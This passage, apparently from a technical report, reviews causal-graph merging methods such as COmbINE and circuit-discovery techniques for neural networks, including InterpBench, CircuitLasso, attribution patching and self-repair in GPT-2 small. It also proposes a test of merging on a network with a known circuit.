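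But running times varied widely for the version of COmbINE that the theorem describes. With only 14 variables and up to five causes, seven runs did not finish, and the slowest of the others took more than four hours.

The limit of about 100 variables applies to the version that considers only paths of up to three steps, on graphs with at most five direct causes per variable. The rule that generated these graphs would put an edge between only about 5% of the 4,950 pairs of variables in a 100-variable graph. A researcher who wants a graph of 100 features has to give up the guarantee of completeness and, as the 10-variable results show, some of the reliability of the solid edges.

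### Proteins in immune cells

Triantafillou and Tsamardinos also applied COmbINE to real data on 14 proteins in human T-cells, a type of immune cell. A mass cytometer can measure only about 30 variables per run, and about half of them are used to identify the type of cell, so different studies measure different proteins.

The analysis combined four data sets from two published studies. The first three came from one donor's blood and did not include the protein pMAPK (the "p" means phosphorylated). Chemical inhibitors suppressed pAkt in the first, pBtk in the second and pErk in the third. The fourth came from another donor's bone marrow and did not include pAkt, pLat or pStat1. An inhibitor suppressed pErk in this set too. Triantafillou and Tsamardinos assumed that the same signalling pathway operates in all healthy donors, and analysed CD4+ and CD8+ T-cells separately.

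They sorted each protein's values into four levels and used a test for categorical data, because relations between proteins are usually nonlinear. They treated the inhibitors as hard interventions. They checked that each inhibitor significantly changed the distribution of its target, but acknowledged that the interventions might not be ideal.

In CD4+ cells, the merged graph contained a direct link between pAkt and pMAPK, although no data set included both. This is the same kind of inference as the edge between Y and Z in the earlier example. In the preprint, Triantafillou and Tsamardinos had reported that pAkt directly causes pMAPK in both kinds of cell, citing earlier evidence that the two proteins interact. In the journal version, they reported only a direct relation in CD4+ cells. The threshold for the independence tests was 0.1 in the preprint and 0.05 in the journal version. If this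 difference caused the change, the study's most interesting result depends on a threshold that has no obviously correct value.

Nobody knows the true graph for these proteins, and Triantafillou and Tsamardinos do not claim that theirs is valid. They present it as a proof of concept and point out that the cells may contain feedback loops, which COmbINE does not allow. Also, only the fourth data set included pMAPK, and in that data set an inhibitor suppressed pErk. The two proteins were never measured together while both were undisturbed, so an influence of pMAPK on pErk, or a hidden common cause of the two, would go unnoticed.

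The study shows that COmbINE can process real, conflicting data on 14 variables, but it provides almost no evidence about the method's accuracy. A neural network would be a better test case because a researcher could check the inferred links directly.

### Later tests without interventions

*ION-C* (Nair, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) reformulates the 2008 ION algorithm for a modern logic solver that can list every solution. Like ION, it merges graphs from data sets without interventions. It also assumes that every hidden common cause is a variable in one of the other data sets, which would rarely be true of a handful of features from a network.

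They tested it on random graphs with 6 to 25 variables, which they split into two to four overlapping groups. The method received the correct graph for each group, so the tests say nothing about chance errors. They do show how much depends on overlap. For dense graphs with eight variables and two groups, the median number of fitting graphs was:

- 25,648 when the groups had two variables in common,
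- 161 when they had four in common,
- 5 when they had six in common.

This supports the earlier argument for recording the same variables in every experiment on a network. Each additional shared variable takes little effort to record and can rule out thousands of graphs.

Nair and colleagues also examined edges that appear in most but not all of the fitting graphs, which COmbINE would draw as dashed. When at least 90% of the fitting graphs matched on whether an edge was present, the majority was right 99.6% of the time on average. With 75% agreement, it was right 97.3% of the time. A dashed edge can thus be nearly certain, and COmbINE's output would be more useful if it gave the level of agreement for each edge. However, these levels may be less reliable when the inputs contain errors, and to compute them the solver has to list or sample the fitting graphs, of which some problems had tens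 or hundreds of millions.

Running times were again unpredictable. In one setting with 15 variables, half the problems took under 1.5 seconds, but one took more than 3.6 hours. With 25 variables, the method finished reliably within its four-hour limit only when the graphs were sparse and the groups overlapped heavily.

Nair and colleagues tested merging on real data from two rounds of the European Social Survey. They chose eight questions about welfare from one round, eight about fairness from the other, and eight that appeared in both. To prevent conflicts, they combined the p-values for the shared questions before merging. Merging produced 2,046 possible graphs, which agreed on 58 of the 66 edges in the original two graphs.

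Of the 64 pairs of questions that nobody had asked together, one stood out because 1,984 of the 2,046 graphs linked views on whether governments should ensure a decent standard of living for the elderly with views on whether top earners' pay is fair. The arrow pointed one way in half of these graphs and the other way in the rest. The link is plausible, but as with the proteins, there was no known answer to compare it with.

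Mooij and colleagues pool the data instead of merging the results. They tested several versions of their method on simulated data and on protein measurements, and concluded that it can outperform leading causal discovery algorithms. Bang and Didelez support their method, which uses the order of the variables, with proofs and small examples, not simulations.

### Exact solvers are faster but still handle few variables

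Researchers have since sped up the previous section's exact methods, which minimise the total weight of the findings they drop. Hyttinen, Saikko and Järvisalo's solver, described in *A Core-Guided Approach to Learning Optimal Causal Graphs*, looks for small sets of findings that cannot all be true, called cores. It then drops the selection of findings with the lowest total weight that includes at least one from every core.

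They proved that seven patterns always form a core. In the simplest, X is independent of both Y and Z, but X and Z become dependent given Y. This is impossible under faithfulness, because conditioning on Y can create that dependence only if Y is dependent on X. Searching for these patterns takes negligible time, so a network researcher could use them to find contradictions within an experiment even when no solver could handle the whole problem.

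Their solver handles a single data set without interventions. *Learning Optimal Cyclic Causal Graphs from Interventional Data*, by Rantanen, Hyttinen and Järvisalo, extended the approach to partly overlapping experiments and added a rule that connects data sets. If X and Y are independent given some variables, they must stay independent when researchers set more variables, because an intervention only removes edges. One could also check ablation results directly against this rule.

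To measure accuracy, Rantanen and colleagues generated 100 acyclic graphs with six variables and simulated three data sets for each, with 300 samples per data set. One data set had no interventions. In each of the other two, they set one variable and hid another. Their method scores each possible edge. With weights based on p-values, the chance that a real edge scored higher than a false one was 96.5% for linear Gaussian data and 93.1% for discrete data. Weights from Bayesian model selection reached at most 93.7% and 88%, respectively. These results give some support to using p-values to resolve conflicts, although the formula for the weights differs from COmbINE's and the results depended on the threshold.

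They also measured solving times on data with nonlinear relations, which they generated with small neural networks. These problems had only six or seven recorded variables and up to five experiments, but took from about a second to an hour to solve. Comparing two solvers revealed an error that could make an earlier program produce wrong graphs, which is a reason to check any merged graph with more than one program.

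It is easy to see why exact methods remain so small. Hyttinen, Saikko and Järvisalo used every possible independence test, and for n variables there are

n(n − 1)/2 × 2ⁿ⁻²

of them. This is 672 tests for 7 variables, about 50 million for 20, and 1.6 × 10³³ for 100. Limiting the number of conditioning variables reduces the count but can also reduce accuracy. When Rantanen and colleagues allowed at most two, their best results fell to 94.9% and 90.1%.

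### How a network's internals differ

A hundred variables form 4,950 pairs, while a network's 30,000 features form 449,985,000, about 90,000 times as many. Computing that many correlations is feasible, but COmbINE also has to consider the paths between each pair. If an edge could join any two variables, each pair would have 9,506 possible three-step paths among 100 variables and about 900 million among 30,000. The order of the layers would rule out many of these paths, but far too many would remain.

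A researcher would therefore have to choose a shortlist of perhaps 100 features. The other 29,900 would then act as latent variables, even if the researcher had recorded them, because the algorithm would run without them. In the simulations, at most 30% of the variables were missing from every data set, compared with 99.7% here. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, since most features are probably irrelevant to any one kind of prompt. But if even a few hundred of them matter, hidden common causes would be far more frequent than in any of the simulations.

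The density of a language model's causal graph is another difficulty. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which carries the output of every layer to all later ones. A feature in a late layer can therefore have tens of thousands of direct causes, whereas the simulations allowed at most ten. Most of these influences are presumably tiny, and the graph might look sparse if those below some cutoff were ignored. The simulations avoided having to choose a cutoff by excluding weak relations between linked variables. In a network, there may be no clear gap between influences that matter and those that do not, so the merged graph could change considerably with the cutoff.

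The relations between features are also nonlinear. Each feature of a sparse autoencoder is zero on most tokens, and a test for linear correlation can miss much of how features depend on each other. The test for categorical data that Triantafillou and Tsamardinos used on proteins does not assume linearity, but it needs far more data. With four levels per variable, conditioning on five variables splits the sample into 1,024 groups. Rare features need even more data, because two independent features that are each active on one token in a thousand are both active on only one token in a million. Rantanen and colleagues used their nonlinear data to measure speed, not accuracy, so their results do not show how well merging handles nonlinear relations.

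Finally, every variable in COmbINE's simulations had its own random noise, which a network's internal variables lack. A more informative simulation would remove the noise, make most variables zero most of the time, include many weak influences, and hide most of the graph. If COmbINE's precision remained high there, it would be worth trying on a shortlist of real features. If precision fell sharply, researchers could identify the condition responsible much more easily than in a trained model, where nobody knows the true graph.

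## Networks with known circuits, and graphs learned from activations

Researchers have also trained small networks to contain a circuit they chose in advance, so a learned graph can be checked against it edge by edge. The closest work to running COmbINE on such a network uses other methods to learn graphs from recorded activations.

### Networks trained to contain a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) released 86 of these networks in *InterpBench*. They started 85 of them from short programs, such as one that computes what fraction of the earlier tokens match a given token. A tool called Tracr compiles each program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network that language models use. We then know the circuit, but the compiled network is unrealistic because most of its weights and activations are zero.

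Gupta and colleagues therefore trained a new network to imitate the compiled one under intervention. They patched a component of the compiled network with its value on another input, patched the matching component of the new network in the same way, and penalised any difference between the two outputs. They also patched components of the new network that had no match, and penalised any change in the output. Without this second penalty, components outside the circuit also contributed to the output.

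The networks suit COmbINE because they were trained with what are in effect randomised patches. The researchers trained the 16 main networks until every patch on held-out inputs had the effect predicted from the circuit. Mean ablation changed the output only when applied to components in the circuit, but zero ablation of components outside the circuit changed it too. This may be because the training allows those components to add a constant to the computation, which zeroing removes.

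The remaining network completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. It has six layers with four heads each, and its circuit is a simplified version of the one that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. A duplicate-token step feeds an inhibition step, which feeds a name mover step. This is the chain D → I → N from the earlier examples, except that each step occupies a whole layer.

### CircuitLasso

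Yin and colleagues tested their method, CircuitLasso, on these networks. It predicts each variable from the variables computed before it, using a weighted sum with as few nonzero weights as possible. If xⱼ is the value of variable j and aᵢⱼ is the weight of variable i in predicting it, the method chooses the weights that minimise

the sum over all inputs and variables of (xⱼ − Σᵢ aᵢⱼxᵢ)², plus λ Σ |aᵢⱼ|.

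The second term adds a penalty of λ for every unit of weight, which pushes weak weights to exactly zero. Each nonzero weight becomes an arrow.

The order of the layers makes CircuitLasso fast. Methods that learn a graph by regression normally have to search for weights that do not form a cycle. CircuitLasso fixes every backward weight at zero, which rules out cycles and splits the problem into separate regressions. Some of the other methods have also done well on simulated data because they could infer the order of the variables from their variances. CircuitLasso can't benefit from this shortcut because the order is already given.

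Yin and colleagues ran CircuitLasso on the 16 main InterpBench networks and the name-completion network. They compared it with two versions of attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of patches. They counted errors using the structural Hamming distance, the number of edges to add, delete or reverse to obtain the true circuit.

| Method | Mean errors per network | Mean runtime |
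|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 s |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 s |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 2.98 | 49.1 s |
| Attribution patching | 3.61 | 33.7 s |

On the 16 main networks, missed edges made up 81% of the errors for linear CircuitLasso, 75% for attribution patching with integrated gradients, and 72% for plain attribution patching.

Three errors per network is a lot for circuits this small. The 16 main networks have 53 true edges in total, and nine of them have two edges each. An empty graph would therefore make 3.3 errors per network on average, compared with about 2.3 for linear CircuitLasso, which found about 43% of the true edges. On case 21, a network with eight edges, CircuitLasso and attribution patching with integrated gradients each made 11 errors, three more than an empty graph would.

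The overall averages also hide a poor result on the name-completion network. Subtracting the other 16 networks' errors from the totals implies about 16 errors on this network for linear CircuitLasso, 17 for attribution patching with integrated gradients and 12 for plain attribution patching.

The guidelines of the software project Mechanistic Validity have the same problem. They treat fewer than five edits as a sign that a graph learned from recordings has recovered the circuit, but an empty graph would pass that test on 13 of the 16 networks.

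The experiment supports the claim that CircuitLasso is faster than attribution patching and about as accurate, but it does not show that regression on normal recordings can recover most of a circuit.

Yin and colleagues "do not claim to recover a complete causal graph of the LLM". They describe the result as a "dependency skeleton", a sparse summary of which variables help predict which others. They give several reasons. The residual stream carries information from earlier layers that the chosen variables do not include, and a sparse autoencoder leaves out part of the activations. Because the network is deterministic, the leftover term in the regression is the error from approximating a nonlinear computation with a linear function, not random noise.

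The missing variables matter most when comparing with COmbINE. If an unrecorded feature affects both I and N, the regression can draw an arrow I → N even if I has no influence on N. COmbINE could draw I ↔ N instead, or leave the edge's marks undecided.

In a case study on GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues recorded 32,768 features in each of the 12 layers on 8,551 sentences, and traced paths between features of neighbouring layers. Some paths look sensible, such as a chain from layer 8 to layer 12 of features that respond to words ending in "-self". But another arrow runs from a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to the "-self" feature in layer 12. Yin and colleagues consider it spurious and suggest that the two ideas often occur in the same sentences.

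A researcher could check this arrow by ablating the hunger feature and recording the "-self" feature. Yin and colleagues ablated whole sets of features in GPT-2 small and found that their circuits explained the model's grammaticality judgements about as well as circuits from an intervention-based method. However, they removed individual edges only in the regression model. This tests whether the regression relies on an edge, but GPT-2 small might not rely on the same edge.

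### Causal Concept Graphs

Substituting the fitted model for the network is a bigger problem in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*. The paper studies GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, on three sets of reasoning questions. For each set, it records the activations of layer 12 on 300 questions, averages them over tokens and trains a sparse autoencoder with 256 features, exactly 13 of which are active on each question. It keeps the 64 most frequently active features.

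The paper then fits a graph to these features. As in CircuitLasso, each feature is modeled as a weighted sum of others, with a penalty on the weights. All the features come from the same layer, so the order of layers can't rule out cycles, and the fitting procedure adds a penalty for them. The three graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows.

To evaluate a graph, the paper picks 20 features with many outgoing arrows and 20 at random. It sets each feature to zero and calculates how much the feature's neighbours in the graph change. The Causal Fidelity Score is the average ratio of the change for a well-connected feature to the change for a random one. The score averaged 5.65 for well-connected features over the three sets of questions. Features chosen for high variance scored 3.38, those chosen for high activation scored 2.48, and random ones scored 1.03.

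These look like ablation results, but the paper's formula never runs GPT-2 Medium with a feature removed. It recomputes the weighted sums with the feature set to zero. If wᵢⱼ is the fitted weight from feature i to feature j and cᵢ is the value of feature i, the predicted change in feature j is exactly

−wᵢⱼcᵢ.

The result therefore depends only on the fitted weights and the original recordings, and would be the same even if ablating feature i in the real network had no effect.

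The comparison with random features also inflates the score. Many random features have no outgoing arrows, so their calculated effect is zero. The formula replaces very small effects with 0.001 before dividing, and caps each ratio at 10. The paper reports that many ratios hit the cap for this reason. If half of the random features had no outgoing arrows and the other half had the same effect as the well-connected ones, the score would be (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, close to the reported result. The paper calls its score a lower bound because of the cap, but also suggests comparing only with random features that have outgoing arrows. That comparison could give a much lower score.

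A more basic objection to the arrows is that features in the same layer cannot influence each other. This holds even across tokens, because information moves between tokens only on the way to a later layer. The recordings come from the questions alone, so the model could not influence its own later activations through text it had written. The true graph of the network's computation over these 64 features therefore has no arrows. Any dependence between the features comes from earlier causes they share or from how the autoencoder computes them. For example, the autoencoder keeps exactly 13 features active, so one feature can become active only if another drops out.

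A researcher who gave COmbINE the order of the layers would rule out all these arrows before looking at the data. The recordings could still help identify groups of features that tend to occur together. To learn what the features do, one could ablate them in GPT-2 Medium and record features in layer 13 or later.

Song, Sun and colleagues, in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, also learn a graph over the features of one layer. Their model has links between features at the same token and from features at earlier tokens to features at later ones. They prove that recorded activations determine the features and their links, up to limited ambiguities, under certain conditions, including independent noise with at most one Gaussian component. Even if the conditions hold, the links describe how concepts follow each other in the activations and cannot be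 steps in the network's computation, for the reason just given.

### Methods that intervene directly

Standard methods for finding circuits intervene in the network but do not merge data sets. COmbINE would have to offer something these methods do not.

#### Pruning connections

Automated Circuit Discovery (ACDC) starts with every connection between components. It works backwards from the output, patching one connection at a time and removing those that barely affect the output (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*). The remaining connections form a circuit for one behaviour. ACDC needs a separate run for each connection, and each decision depends on the connections it has already removed. According to *MechRL* (2026), existing methods also start from scratch for each new behaviour. *MechRL* trains an agent by reinforcement learning to do the pruning, so that it can reuse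 what it has learned.

#### Attribution patching

Attribution patching avoids the separate runs. The effect of patching variable a from its normal value to its value on another prompt is approximately

(gradient of the output score with respect to a) × (patched value − normal value).

Marks and colleagues explain that two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every variable at once. The integrated-gradients version averages the gradient over several points between the two values, which is slower but more accurate. They then keep the features and connections whose estimated effects exceed chosen thresholds.

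The size of such a circuit depends heavily on what counts as a variable. For subject-verb agreement, Marks and colleagues needed about 100 features to explain most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small model, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half of it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this comparison in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They recorded neurons inside each neuron block, before the block mixes their values into its output, and used a different gradient method. With these changes, about 200 neurons explained nearly all of the performance of Llama 3.1 8B on the same kind of task. This is encouraging for COmbINE, which is limited to about 100 variables, because a shortlist of a few hundred is much closer to that limit than one of tens of thousands.

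#### Accuracy on known circuits

On InterpBench, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC and attribution patching with integrated gradients were statistically indistinguishable, while plain attribution patching did poorly. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran these methods on 15 InterpBench networks and one that they trained in the same way. They also trained a graph neural network on other networks with known circuits and used it to predict the new ones. When no method could return more edges than the true circuit has, the median results were:

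| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Attribution patching | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Graph neural network | 0.53 | 0.46 |

Even with full access to a small network, direct methods miss around 40% of the edges. The task looks much easier when measured by how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one, another common measure. The graph neural network did this about 95% of the time in the median network. But true edges make up only about 6% of the candidate edges in the median network, so false edges can still outnumber true ones near the top of the ranking.

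#### Attribution graphs and single-feature ablation

An attribution graph traces how learned features feed into one another and the output on a single prompt. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that features with similar descriptions can have different causal effects, and describes a May 2026 comparison that tests whether the connections help tell such features apart. This test is stricter than checking whether a graph looks plausible, and one could also apply it to a merged graph.

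The blog post *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small’s Residual Stream* takes the most literal approach, ablating each feature in turn on a fixed prompt and recording the effects on the next layer's features. On the prompt "Copyright (C", it found four chains of features, two of them apparently about words starting with C, one about parentheses and one about acronyms.

The post then ablated each chain on a new prompt and, as a control, an arbitrary chain of the same size. Ablating the parentheses chain lowered the probability of a closing parenthesis from 42% to about zero, while the control lowered it by only three percentage points. The acronym chain also passed this test. But for both chains about C-words, ablating the control removed the model's top prediction just as completely as ablating the chain. Keeping only the features in the chains and ablating everything else ruined the output. So direct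 interventions can produce a clear graph that still fails to predict the result of the next intervention.

#### A map from the weights alone

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) compares pairs of components without running the network. For each pair, a coefficient between 0 and 1 measures how closely the directions the earlier component writes to match those the later one reads from. Mapping all 630 million pairs in GPT-2 small, counting single neurons as components, takes 15 seconds. The map shows which components could communicate easily, whereas an attribution graph shows what the network uses on one prompt. Between 70% and 89% of head pairs match clearly better or clearly worse than chance, so the map leaves many candidates. It could help a researcher choose a shortlist for COmbINE.

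#### Where merging could help

| Method | What it returns | What a merged graph could add |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | One circuit for one behaviour | Links between variables whether or not they affect that behaviour, and a mark on undecided edges |
| Attribution patching | Estimated effects on one output score | Hidden common causes, and conclusions from several experiments |
| Attribution graph | Feature links for one prompt | Links that hold across many prompts |
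| Single-feature ablation | Effects on the next layer for one prompt | Combined evidence from ablations of different features |
| Communication map | Possible links for the whole network | Evidence that the network uses a link |

A researcher could get many of these advantages without hidden variables by patching several features at random and analysing the complete recordings together. This would also help with the earlier problem of two components that can each do the same job. Suppose the output is 1 if A or B is 1, and both are 1 on a particular prompt. Patching either one alone to 0 leaves the output unchanged. ACDC will remove the connection it tests first and keep the other. With independent random patches that set each to 1 half the time, the output is always 1 when A is 1, but only half the time when A is 0. The same is true of B, so both influences can be detected in the data.

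COmbINE's more distinctive use is drawing conclusions about variables that nobody recorded together. None of the direct methods is designed for this, because researchers using them can record whatever variables they need. An experiment on a known circuit could show whether conclusions drawn with COmbINE are reliable.

### A direct test

The design below is a proposal to take a network whose circuit we know, hide different variables in different data sets, and see whether COmbINE recovers the hidden links.

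#### Choosing the network

The name-completion network would make a poor test, although its circuit, the chain D → I → N, makes it seem like a natural choice. If the names vary between sentences, they influence both the inhibition step and the name mover step, which adds a hidden common cause. If the names stay the same, the value of D may determine everything after it, which would violate faithfulness.

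A better choice is a three-layer InterpBench network with four heads and one block of neurons per layer. Its 15 components and the output score make 16 variables. The order of the layers allows 102 arrows among them, because heads in the same layer cannot influence each other. This size is within the range of COmbINE's simulations and matches the median in Tan and colleagues' set of 16 networks.

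Using that set is safer than sampling InterpBench at random, because Tan and colleagues found that 48 of the networks had the same circuits as networks they kept, and that one was defective. Counting duplicates as separate tests would make the results look more certain than they are.

#### Hiding the variables

Five of the ten data sets given to COmbINE leave out three components, and the other five leave out a different three. No data set contains components from both groups, so the nine pairs with one component from each group never appear together. The other ten variables appear in every data set.

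Randomly chosen groups would have only about half a true edge on average across the nine pairs, so the researcher should choose groups with at least two true edges between them, without giving COmbINE this information.

In each set of five data sets, one has no patches. In the other four, the researcher patches some of the recorded components, taking each value from a separate random input. Patching two components per data set would be enough to patch all 15 at least once. Repeating the test with six per data set would be worthwhile, because every component ultimately depends on the same input. Many pairs will have hidden common causes as a result, and patching more components removes more of them.

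Ten thousand inputs per data set would require 100,000 runs, which take little compute for networks this small. The researcher would record every imposed value and keep every run, whatever the output. Since each component outputs a list of numbers, the researcher should use an independence test that accepts lists. Reducing each list to one number could create the weak false dependences described earlier.

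COmbINE would also receive the order of the layers. Each data set hides only three components, so a route that passes only through hidden components has at most four steps. Raising the limit on path length from three to four would cover all such routes.

#### Preparing an answer key

InterpBench's circuits can omit real causal effects between components. The networks' training penalised components outside the circuit for affecting the output, but not for responding to components inside it. A head outside the circuit might therefore respond to a component inside it without contributing to the output. An arrow from that component to the head would be correct in COmbINE's graph, but the InterpBench circuit would not include it.

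The researcher can make a better key by path patching each of the 102 possible connections and recording whether the receiving component changes. The researcher should set a cutoff for how large a change must be to count before running COmbINE.

The scoring also has to allow for hidden common causes, because COmbINE may correctly join two heads with a two-headed arrow if they read the same word. The main score should therefore count an edge as a claim of influence only if it has a solid tail at the earlier component. The researcher can then calculate precision and recall for these arrows, both for all the pairs and for the nine red-blue pairs alone. As in COmbINE's own simulations, the researcher should also report the share of pairs left undecided, again for both sets.

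#### Baselines

| Baseline | What it receives | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|---|
| Empty graph | Nothing | Whether a low error count reflects any skill |
| All arrows found in single data sets | The same incomplete data | Whether merging adds anything |
| COmbINE with nothing hidden | All 16 variables in every data set | How much accuracy is lost by hiding variables |
| Communication map | The weights | Whether COmbINE beats a simple guess on red-blue pairs |
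| CircuitLasso | All 16 variables, without patches | Whether the patches help |
| ACDC and attribution patching | Full access to the network | How far COmbINE is from current methods |

The communication map may be a strong alternative to COmbINE. Tan and colleagues point out that InterpBench networks have no normalisation layers, which rescale activations in ordinary language models. The weights therefore describe exactly how one component's output enters the next one's input. If the best-matched red-blue pairs in the map are correct more often than COmbINE's arrows, there is little reason to merge experiments on a network whose weights are available.

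With eight networks and 40 choices of groups for each, the test would include 320 merges and at least 640 hidden edges. The same true edges would recur in many merges, so the researcher should calculate uncertainty by network instead of treating the merges as independent.

#### Interpreting the result

If COmbINE did poorly even with nothing hidden, the likely causes would be wrong independence tests or a failure of faithfulness, not merging. If it did well with complete recordings but drew wrong arrows between red and blue components, the errors would come from its inferences about pairs that were not recorded together. If it left nearly all red-blue pairs undecided, its conclusions might be sound, but a researcher would learn more by recording those pairs together.

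Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that cannot find accurate circuits in InterpBench will not give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Success on InterpBench would be less informative than failure, because each network carries out only one task and, unlike an ordinary language model, was trained so that every patch has the effect its circuit predicts.

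## Experiments on trained models: self-repair and lasting conflicts

Ordinary language models are not trained to respond to patches as their circuits predict. When researchers ablate one part of such a model, other parts often change their output and make up for some of the loss, an effect called self-repair. This makes it harder to merge experiments, because two of them can contradict each other even with correct tests and unlimited samples.

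### How GPT-2 small makes up for missing heads

The best-measured example is the Mary-and-John task. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the margin by which the model's score for "Mary" exceeds its score for "John". The margin averaged 2.57 in the intact model, and the three main name mover heads contributed 2.52 directly. But replacing those heads' outputs with zeros reduced the margin by only 0.28.

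They attribute this to the eight backup heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, whose direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To check that the rise mattered, they removed the main heads again but froze the backups at their normal outputs. The margin fell by a further 0.57.

The backups supplied only about half of the compensation. The other 133 heads went from lowering the margin by 0.77 to raising it by 0.39, a slightly larger change than the backups'. Some of this probably came from heads that normally lower the right answer's score. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the self-repair on this task to two such heads. The name movers make these heads attend more to the correct name, and the heads then lower its score. Without the name movers, they attend to it less and lower its score less. By contrast, the name movers normally make the backups attend less to the correct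 name, so without them, the backups attend to it more and copy it.

Single ablations reveal little of this. When Gong and colleagues ablated the three main heads and eight backups one at a time, the losses added up to 0.67, but ablating all eleven together caused a loss of 1.30.

Self-repair also occurs in other models. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported it in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was completing factual statements. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The developers had trained this model without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so self-repair does not depend on training with parts switched off. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair after ablating individual heads on a million tokens of ordinary text. It found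 self-repair in models of various sizes and families, but the repair was incomplete, so ablating a head still made a small, noticeable difference.

### Finding backups with conditional co-ablation

In July 2026, Gong and colleagues proposed a method for finding backups, conditional co-ablation (CoAx). The user supplies a set of main components. CoAx ablates every other component twice, once in the intact model and once with the main components removed, and ranks components by how much their effect grows:

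score(u) = E(effect of u with the main components removed) − E(effect of u in the intact model).

E measures how much an ablation changes the model's next-token scores. It is the variance of those changes across tokens, weighted by the intact model's probabilities and averaged over prompts. An ablation that raises every score by the same amount leaves the model's predictions unchanged, and its E is zero.

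Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model cannot always identify a backup. Let q be 1 when the main components are present and 0 when they are not, and let b be the activation of a backup, normally 1. Suppose the score for the right answer is

q + (1 − q)b.

In the intact model, the score equals 1 whatever the value of b, so ablating the backup has no effect and the gradient with respect to b is zero. The same is true of an irrelevant component whose activation is also normally 1, so no ranking based on activations, gradients and single ablations can distinguish the two. Once the main components are removed, the score equals b, so ablating the backup reduces it to zero, while ablating the irrelevant component still has no effect.

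Gong and colleagues tested how well CoAx picked out the eight known backups among 141 heads in GPT-2 small. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen head that is not a backup. Random guessing would give 0.5. AtP* is an improved version of attribution patching.

| Basis of the ranking | Result |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
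| AtP* in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Ablation with the main heads removed | 0.758 |
| Correlation with the main heads' output sizes in the intact model | 0.93 |
| Growth in the AtP* estimate when the main heads are removed | 0.938 |
| CoAx | 0.941 |

The gain comes from comparing the two conditions, since AtP* does almost as well when used the same way. The gain also depends on removing the right heads. As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the main heads in depth, damage to the margin and overall effect on the output. When they removed these sets instead, the result fell to about 0.40.

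A score of 0.941 still leaves many errors near the top of the ranking, because only 8 of the 141 heads are backups. Four of CoAx's top eight heads were known backups. (Some of the others may be real backups that Wang and colleagues missed.)

The evidence from eight other models is weaker. Nobody has documented their backup heads, so Gong and colleagues removed four heads that continue repeated sequences and then measured the damage from ablating ten more that CoAx had selected. In all eight models, this did more damage than ablating ten random heads. But averaged over model families, CoAx's heads did 6.70 times as much damage as random heads, while heads that AtP* selected in the intact model did 6.86 times as much. The comparison therefore does not show that finding these heads requires removing the main heads first. In a separate test on GPT-2 small, CoAx's ranking had an average correlation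 of only 0.12 with how much repair each head did.

The correlation result in the table is encouraging for merging. The proof covers measurements of one component at a time, but COmbINE tests pairs of variables. In GPT-2 small, the backup heads' outputs already vary with those of the main heads in normal runs.

### Whether backups switch on or were active all along

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that compensating components already counteract the main signal in the intact model and that ablation only removes that signal.

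Ahmad and colleagues studied four models that classified statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the classification. The researchers changed these neurons in steps from their normal values to their values for a matching statement with the opposite answer. At each step, they measured how much other parts of the network contributed to the classification.

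The contributions followed straight lines, whereas the contribution of a part that switches on would stay constant up to some point and then rise. Of the 81 downstream parts examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these counteracted the main neurons. Lines fitted to three steps also predicted the steps in between fairly well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the same pattern, and all seven counteracted the main signal.

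Gong and colleagues' own data fit this account. They scaled down the main heads in steps of a quarter and measured the damage from ablating a backup at each step. The damage rose almost linearly, from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104. However, both sets of results are averages over many prompts, so heads that switch on abruptly, but at different points on different prompts, could also produce a straight line.

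The difference matters for merging experiments. If a later part Q subtracts some of what a main part P contributes, the graph already contains the edge P → Q, and ablating P reveals no new edge. But if Q receives the same signal as P and is inactive only while P is working, ablating P can reveal an edge that did not show up in data from the intact network.

### A rule about new edges

COmbINE's assumptions rule out some new edges of this kind. The rule below and the toy network after it are original to this report, but the proof uses only definitions and a theorem from Triantafillou and Tsamardinos.

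**If an experiment with interventions finds an edge between X and Y, then so must any experiment without interventions that records X and Y and no variables that the first experiment left out.**

The proof follows an inducing path from one experiment to the other:

1. The edge in the first experiment means that there is an inducing path between X and Y in the graph that remains after the intervention.
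2. An intervention only removes edges, so the same path exists in the original graph, with the same colliders.
3. Every non-collider on the path is latent in the first experiment. The second experiment recorded no additional variables, so these variables are latent there too.
4. Every collider on the path influences X or Y through arrows that survived the intervention. Those arrows are also in the original graph.
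5. The path is therefore inducing in the second experiment. By faithfulness, X and Y must be dependent there whichever recorded variables we condition on, so the second experiment must find an edge.

The condition about recorded variables is necessary. In the chain D → I → N, a team that patches some other head and records only D and N will find an edge between them. A second team that also records I can condition on it and correctly find no edge between D and N.

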